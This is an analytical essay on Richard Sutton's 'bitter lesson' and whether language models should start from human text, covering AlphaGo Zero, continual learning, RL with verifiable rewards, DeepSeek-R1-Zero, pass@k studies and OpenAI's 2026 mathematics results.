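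That score exaggerates the harm done by the human games, since AlphaGo Zero also had a better network and training method. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it shared AlphaGo Zero's network design and learning algorithm, but started from human games and kept some hand-designed inputs. Master won all 60 online games it played against leading professionals. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89 games to 11. In another experiment, DeepMind trained a network of the same design only to imitate human players. It played better than the self-taught program at first and stayed better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program became the stronger player within a day.

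In Go, human knowledge gave a program a head start and probably lowered the level it eventually reached. Sutton told the Sequoia hosts that the success of the self-taught programs made him feel vindicated, though "it could have gone either way". But using human games did not stop DeepMind from abandoning them 19 months after the Lee match, and Silver led the work on both programs. By then the version that started from human games had beaten the best human players.

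Silver and Sutton's example of the new era also begins with human work. DeepMind's AlphaProof started with around 100,000 formal proofs written by mathematicians, then generated 100 million more through RL with the help of a proof checker. It was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. If this counts as learning from experience, then starting with human knowledge has not always turned out badly.

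Language model developers may find it harder to give up human knowledge than DeepMind did. A Go program that plays at random can learn from its games because each one ends with a winner, but a network that produced random tokens would almost never write a correct proof or a working program to learn from. Javed also thinks the large laboratories are too tied to their products to accept a new approach that will perform worse before it performs better. This commercial explanation is more convincing than the idea that developers are attached to human knowledge, although Javed hopes to compete with those laboratories.

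Sutton's "always" also describes the past and may not apply to the future. Patel asked whether hand-crafted solutions might make sense again once AI systems can do research, since the number of researchers would then grow along with computation. Sutton replied that the lesson is "an empirical observation about a particular period in history", and that what held for 70 years need not hold for the next 70. He can therefore use the record to warn language model developers, but not to prove that they will fail.

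### Learning that does not stop

Sutton's alternative is an agent that keeps learning for as long as it runs. As he described it to Patel, the agent repeatedly senses something, acts and receives a reward, and its knowledge consists of predictions about this stream. It can predict the result of an action, take the action and correct the prediction if it was wrong. An LLM's weights stay fixed once its developer releases it. The model can use what a person tells it during a conversation, and a product can save notes about that person, but neither changes the weights. Sutton finds it strange that anyone expects PhD-level expertise from something that "doesn't learn at all anymore".

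Sutton takes the idea from animals. No one can show an infant how to move its muscles, so it has to learn by trying. Patel brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that people could never have worked out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic and had to copy their elders. Sutton agreed with Henrich but called imitation "a small thing on top of" trial and error and prediction. That may be a fair description of how people develop, but it doesn't settle which kind of learning engineers should build first.

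Some companies already update their models after release. The Sequoia hosts mentioned the autocomplete model of Cursor, a code editor, and Javed accepted it as a case of continual learning. As he understands it, Cursor gathers data from thousands or millions of users and then makes one update for all of them, so a person who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else. Javed also said that developers can do as much pretraining as they like and that the big disagreement is only about what comes after, which puts him much closer to the language model developers than the talk of a dead end suggests.

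The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, which happens when a network adjusts all its weights to fit one new example and ruins what it learned before. Sutton considers this "totally curable". He would give every weight its own step size, which controls how far a single update can move it, and have the network learn these step sizes. Most weights would then barely move. He would combine this with continual backpropagation, which he and his colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. Ordinary backpropagation works out how to change each weight to reduce the error. The weights start out random, which gives the network varied features to build on, but training gradually reduces that variety. Continual backpropagation keeps adding new units with random weights, and further training shows which of them are useful.

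Javed doubts that developers could add these methods to an existing LLM. A network has to learn how to learn while it acquires its knowledge, so developers would need to train a new one from scratch. If he is right, today's LLMs are a poor starting point for technical reasons, regardless of their builders' psychology. But the new network could still learn from human text.

Sutton and Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, in July 2026 to build agents of this kind. They are aiming for a trillion-parameter system that runs on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses. Javed admits that this is impossible with current hardware, since storing that many parameters alone would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton assumes that efficiency will double every 18 months, a hundredfold improvement in ten years, so a system that needs 2,000 watts today would then need 20. Javed thinks the right algorithm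 could already run such a system on less than 2,000 watts, but they have not demonstrated one.

Sutton therefore now has a commercial interest in the limits of LLMs. He mentioned during the interview that he had talked to the hosts, who are from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, "about investing today". He was already expressing his opinions in Toronto in 2016, before he had this interest, but it is a reason for more caution about his forecasts, such as the suggestion that LLMs "might be at risk" once continual learning works.

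## The test case: language models that go on to learn by trial and error

Developers already train language models by trial and error, though mostly before release. After pretraining a model on human text, they use RL to train it on tasks such as solving mathematics problems or repairing software. In the September 2025 interview, Patel defended this order. He argued that pretraining gives a model a good "prior", a starting sense of which approaches to a problem are reasonable, so that it gets some answers right and RL can build on them.

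Sutton disagreed. He argued that prior knowledge is an initial belief about what is true, so there must be a truth to compare it with. In RL, the right action is the one that brings the most reward. Someone who predicts what will happen can also check the prediction against what does happen. Sutton thinks an LLM has no such test because it has no goal, and without a goal "there's no right thing to say". When Patel suggested that predicting the next token was a goal, Sutton answered that a real goal involves changing the world, and that predicting tokens does not influence them.

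This is a fair description of pretraining on its own. But once a developer rewards correct proofs, there is a right answer, and the pretrained model's guesses are better or worse hints about it. Sutton said that people can supply prior knowledge when a learner has some way to check it. Patel then brought up a model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that "the math problems are different" and accepted that such a model can have the goal of finding a proof. So his argument about goals doesn't rule out RL on top of an LLM. It leaves open how many tasks have a usable reward and whether human text is a good starting point for them.

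### Fossil fuel and ghosts

Patel (2025), in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, replied at more length the following month. He borrowed a comparison between pretraining data and fossil fuel from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Fossil fuel will run out, but no society could have gone straight from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels. Patel expects that a method that starts from nothing will eventually beat everything trained on human data, but he denies that the first human-level AI has to work that way. He points out that AlphaGo was superhuman even though it was trained on human games. He also expects that if LLMs reach human level first, the systems they build will follow Sutton's vision. The two men hardly disagree about the long run, which is the subject of the 2019 essay.

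Patel also argued that imitation is just RL with very short episodes, in which the model guesses one token and is rewarded according to how well it predicted the real one. This comparison leaves out that an RL agent has to try other actions to find out whether they are better, whereas the training text supplies the right token every time. Patel's point about the amount of feedback is stronger. A model that learns only from whether its final answer was right gets about one bit of information per attempt, and an attempt may run to tens of thousands of tokens. In pretraining it gets feedback on every token, which makes text a much more efficient way to set billions of weights initially.

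Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, also gave pretraining this role in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025). He starts from Sutton's comparison with animals, which learn without anyone labelling the right action. But a zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth. Karpathy argues that it could not have learned this by twitching its muscles at random, so evolution must have supplied most of the skill. Engineers can't rerun evolution, but they can pretrain models on the internet, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution". He calls the resulting models ghosts because they are imperfect replicas of human documents, not animals that grew up in a world.

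The zebra is good evidence that a learner needs a starting point, but weaker evidence that the starting point should be human text, because evolution found the zebra's by trial and error. Karpathy agrees with Sutton that LLMs do not fully live up to the bitter lesson, since people write the pretraining text, curate the examples for later training and tune the mixture of RL tasks. He treats the lesson as an ideal to pursue and perhaps never reach. He also doubts that AlphaZero shows the ideal is attainable, because Go is a simple, closed game compared with the real world.

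### How the training works

RL with verifiable rewards needs problems whose answers a program can check. The model first writes several answers to the same problem. They differ because it picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has predicted. The program then gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a common version of the method, the training algorithm compares each answer with the rest of its group:

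A_i = (r_i − m) / s

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, m is the average reward in the group, and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. The algorithm changes the weights to make the tokens of answer i more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative. It also limits the size of each update, so that one lucky group cannot change the model too much.

If four of 16 answers are right, m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The practical case for pretraining is that it makes right answers common enough for the model to learn from them. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt will get at least one right answer in 81% of groups of 16. With a one-in-a-million chance, it would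 need about 60,000 groups to get one right answer.

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave the best-known early demonstration in January 2025, in its paper *DeepSeek-R1*. Its researchers took a model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens and applied RL directly, without first showing it worked solutions. They rewarded correct final answers, programs that passed their tests, and answers in the required format. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students. When the researchers took the most common of 64 answers to each question, the score rose to 86.7%. The model also began to write longer solutions and go back over its own steps without being shown how.

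R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages, so DeepSeek added thousands of readable examples before the RL stage for the finished product. People had also chosen the problems, although R1-Zero found its own way of solving them. Patel, setting out Sutton's side of the argument, describes such tasks as "human furnished playgrounds" for skills that developers have picked in advance.

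### New abilities or old ones

A model might score higher after RL only because it has become more reliable at problems it could already solve, so a higher score does not show that RL taught it anything new. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested this in April 2025, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. With one attempt, models trained by RL did better than the pretrained models they came from, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the pretrained models caught up and usually overtook them.

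A made-up case shows how reinforcement learning (RL) can raise a model's score on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a pretrained model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After RL, it always solves the first and never the second. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 5% to 50%. But in 100 attempts the old model would almost certainly have solved both problems, while the new one still solves only one. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RL methods mostly make a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and narrow the range of solutions it tries. If that holds in general, human text limits what later trial and error can achieve, much as Sutton fears.

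Two replies from 2025 weaken this conclusion. Xumeng Wen and colleagues pointed out that a model given hundreds of attempts can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. When they counted only solutions whose reasoning was also correct, the RL-trained model kept its advantage however many attempts they allowed. In Nvidia's ProRL project, Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a small model with RL for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. So the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found may be partly due to short training on a narrow set of problems.

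Pass@k is also a limited test, because a language model gives almost every string of tokens some tiny probability and would eventually write any proof if it had unlimited attempts. Saying that a solution was "already in" the pretrained model is only meaningful if the model could have found it with a realistic amount of computation. A better test is whether a model that began with human text can find things that people had not.

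### Sutton's account of discovery

Sutton addressed this directly in *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a speech on May 31, 2026. His 2019 essay had ended with a wish for agents that can discover, and in the speech he explained what they would need. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, discovery requires a system to produce different options (variation), find out which are good (evaluation) and keep using those (selective retention). Sutton finds the same process in evolution, the scientific method, search and RL.

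A model that has only learned to imitate examples produces plenty of variation but cannot evaluate it. Its good outputs are usually good because the source material was, and when it goes beyond that material it has no way to distinguish valuable ideas from mistakes. Sutton says that such novelty "flickers into existence" and is lost if nobody recognises its value. He accepts that people can do the evaluating, for example by picking the best of several generated images, and that imitation can be very useful when it is faster or cheaper than the original.

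Sutton then names systems that he considers capable of "true creativity and true discovery", including AlphaGo, AlphaProof, Claude Code and AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. The Decoder explains the exemption more generally, saying that a language model with search, a proof checker, tools or RL can become part of a discovery system. AlphaFold fits the list poorly because it learned mainly from structures that scientists had already determined by experiment. Claude Code matters more for the dispute with Patel because it is built around a pretrained LLM.

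Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan University, objected that Sutton defines LLMs too narrowly. He seems right about how people use the term. By 2026, an LLM had normally been through RL and could often run code or search the web, so Sutton's criticism applies to one stage of training more than to the finished product. R1-Zero already had all three of Sutton's ingredients during training: it sampled different answers, a program checked them, and the successful ones changed its weights. The narrow definition is useful for separating what imitation contributes from what evaluation adds. But it also makes the speech much less of a challenge to the companies that build LLMs, because they can accept nearly all of it and carry on.

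### Mathematics as a test

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of these problems and settled special cases of another 27%. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved around 6% of them. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from one prompt to one AI agent. An average result took about as much computation as three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this much computation costs between $100 and $1,000.

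One of the papers concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The model proved that none of the zeros has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out only a thin, narrowing part of the region where zeros could lie. Leech and colleagues question how original the method is, since the paper's stated main contribution is making two existing techniques compatible. But much of human mathematics advances this way, and nobody had combined these two techniques before.

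Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that waves can focus extremely sharply only for a very short time, so at a typical moment they focus much less than in the worst case. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The models proved it in every dimension, which also settles two other central problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, on the Chinese news site DoNews, that the key was a newly constructed auxiliary equation. OpenAI had the proof on October 18 and a version checked in Lean the next day.

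No human text contained these proofs, which is strong evidence that a model that starts from human text can do more than repeat or rearrange what people already know. At least in mathematics, it also weakens Sutton's warning that starting with human knowledge has always turned out badly in practice. Text still may not be the best place to start, because a program that begins with only axioms might overtake these models, as AlphaGo Zero overtook its predecessors.

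It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to RL. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes the model only as an "internal frontier model". The company published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, with condensed summaries of the model's attempts, and these cannot show how the model learned. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* attributes results announced in August to an internal version of Astra, then the company's next major model. OpenAI's earlier reasoning models combined pretraining on text with RL, and the October model very probably did too. But outsiders can't tell how much human-written mathematics it was trained on, how much RL it went through or what it was rewarded for.

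Sutton could also repeat his answer to Patel. He said that mathematics means working out the consequences of known assumptions, which he compared to standard planning, whereas "the empirical world has to be learned". The distinction is sound and matches his argument against simulators. An LLM's success in mathematics is not evidence that it can learn how a robot's motors will wear.

But Go and chess also have known rules, and they are Sutton's best cases of human knowledge holding a program back. If they count as evidence about where AI should start, so does mathematics, where models that began with human text have succeeded. Knowing the rules also doesn't make a hard proof much easier to find. A Go player chooses among at most 361 points, while a mathematician can introduce any new definition or equation at any step. Human writing probably helps a model most by suggesting which definitions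 and equations are worth trying.

### Who does the evaluating

The mathematics results are consistent with Sutton's claim that discovery needs evaluation, and they show that errors can get through when there is too little of it. A day after the October 6 release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. A complete Lean proof would have exposed it, but only 42% of the results came with one. OpenAI warned in its notes, quoted in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that some of the others "could have issues".

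The order of events is harder to reconcile with Sutton's view. For the August results and for local smoothing, the argument came first and the Lean version afterwards, so during the search the model seems to have relied largely on its own judgement of which ideas were working. Sutton says that a model trained only to imitate lacks this ability. If these models acquired it through RL, he is right that imitation was not enough, but the ability can evidently be added to a model that began by imitating.

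Results could also be retained without continual learning. Four other papers in the October release cite the zeta result. Another, on whether an algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions, depends on two further results from the same release. The model's weights need not have changed between these papers, because a model can use earlier written proofs, as human mathematicians do. This is a narrower kind of learning than Sutton wants. A model can learn from a written proof that a theorem is true, but it may not get any better at finding the next one.

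People still supplied the goals. They chose the 4,000 problems, and a proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true but not whether it matters. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the mathematicians who advise OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

Most of science has no automatic check. In one study from June 2026, 6,749 scientists rated ideas that LLMs had produced. Sutton allows people to provide this kind of evaluation, but it takes far more human time than running Lean. Experts may also undervalue a good idea that nobody has tried, as Silver and Sutton pointed out. High ratings would show that a model can write proposals that scientists like, which it could have learned from scientists' own proposals. To find out whether an idea is right, somebody has to run the experiment. A model that learns from the result is learning from experience,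 much as Sutton recommends, even if it began with human text.
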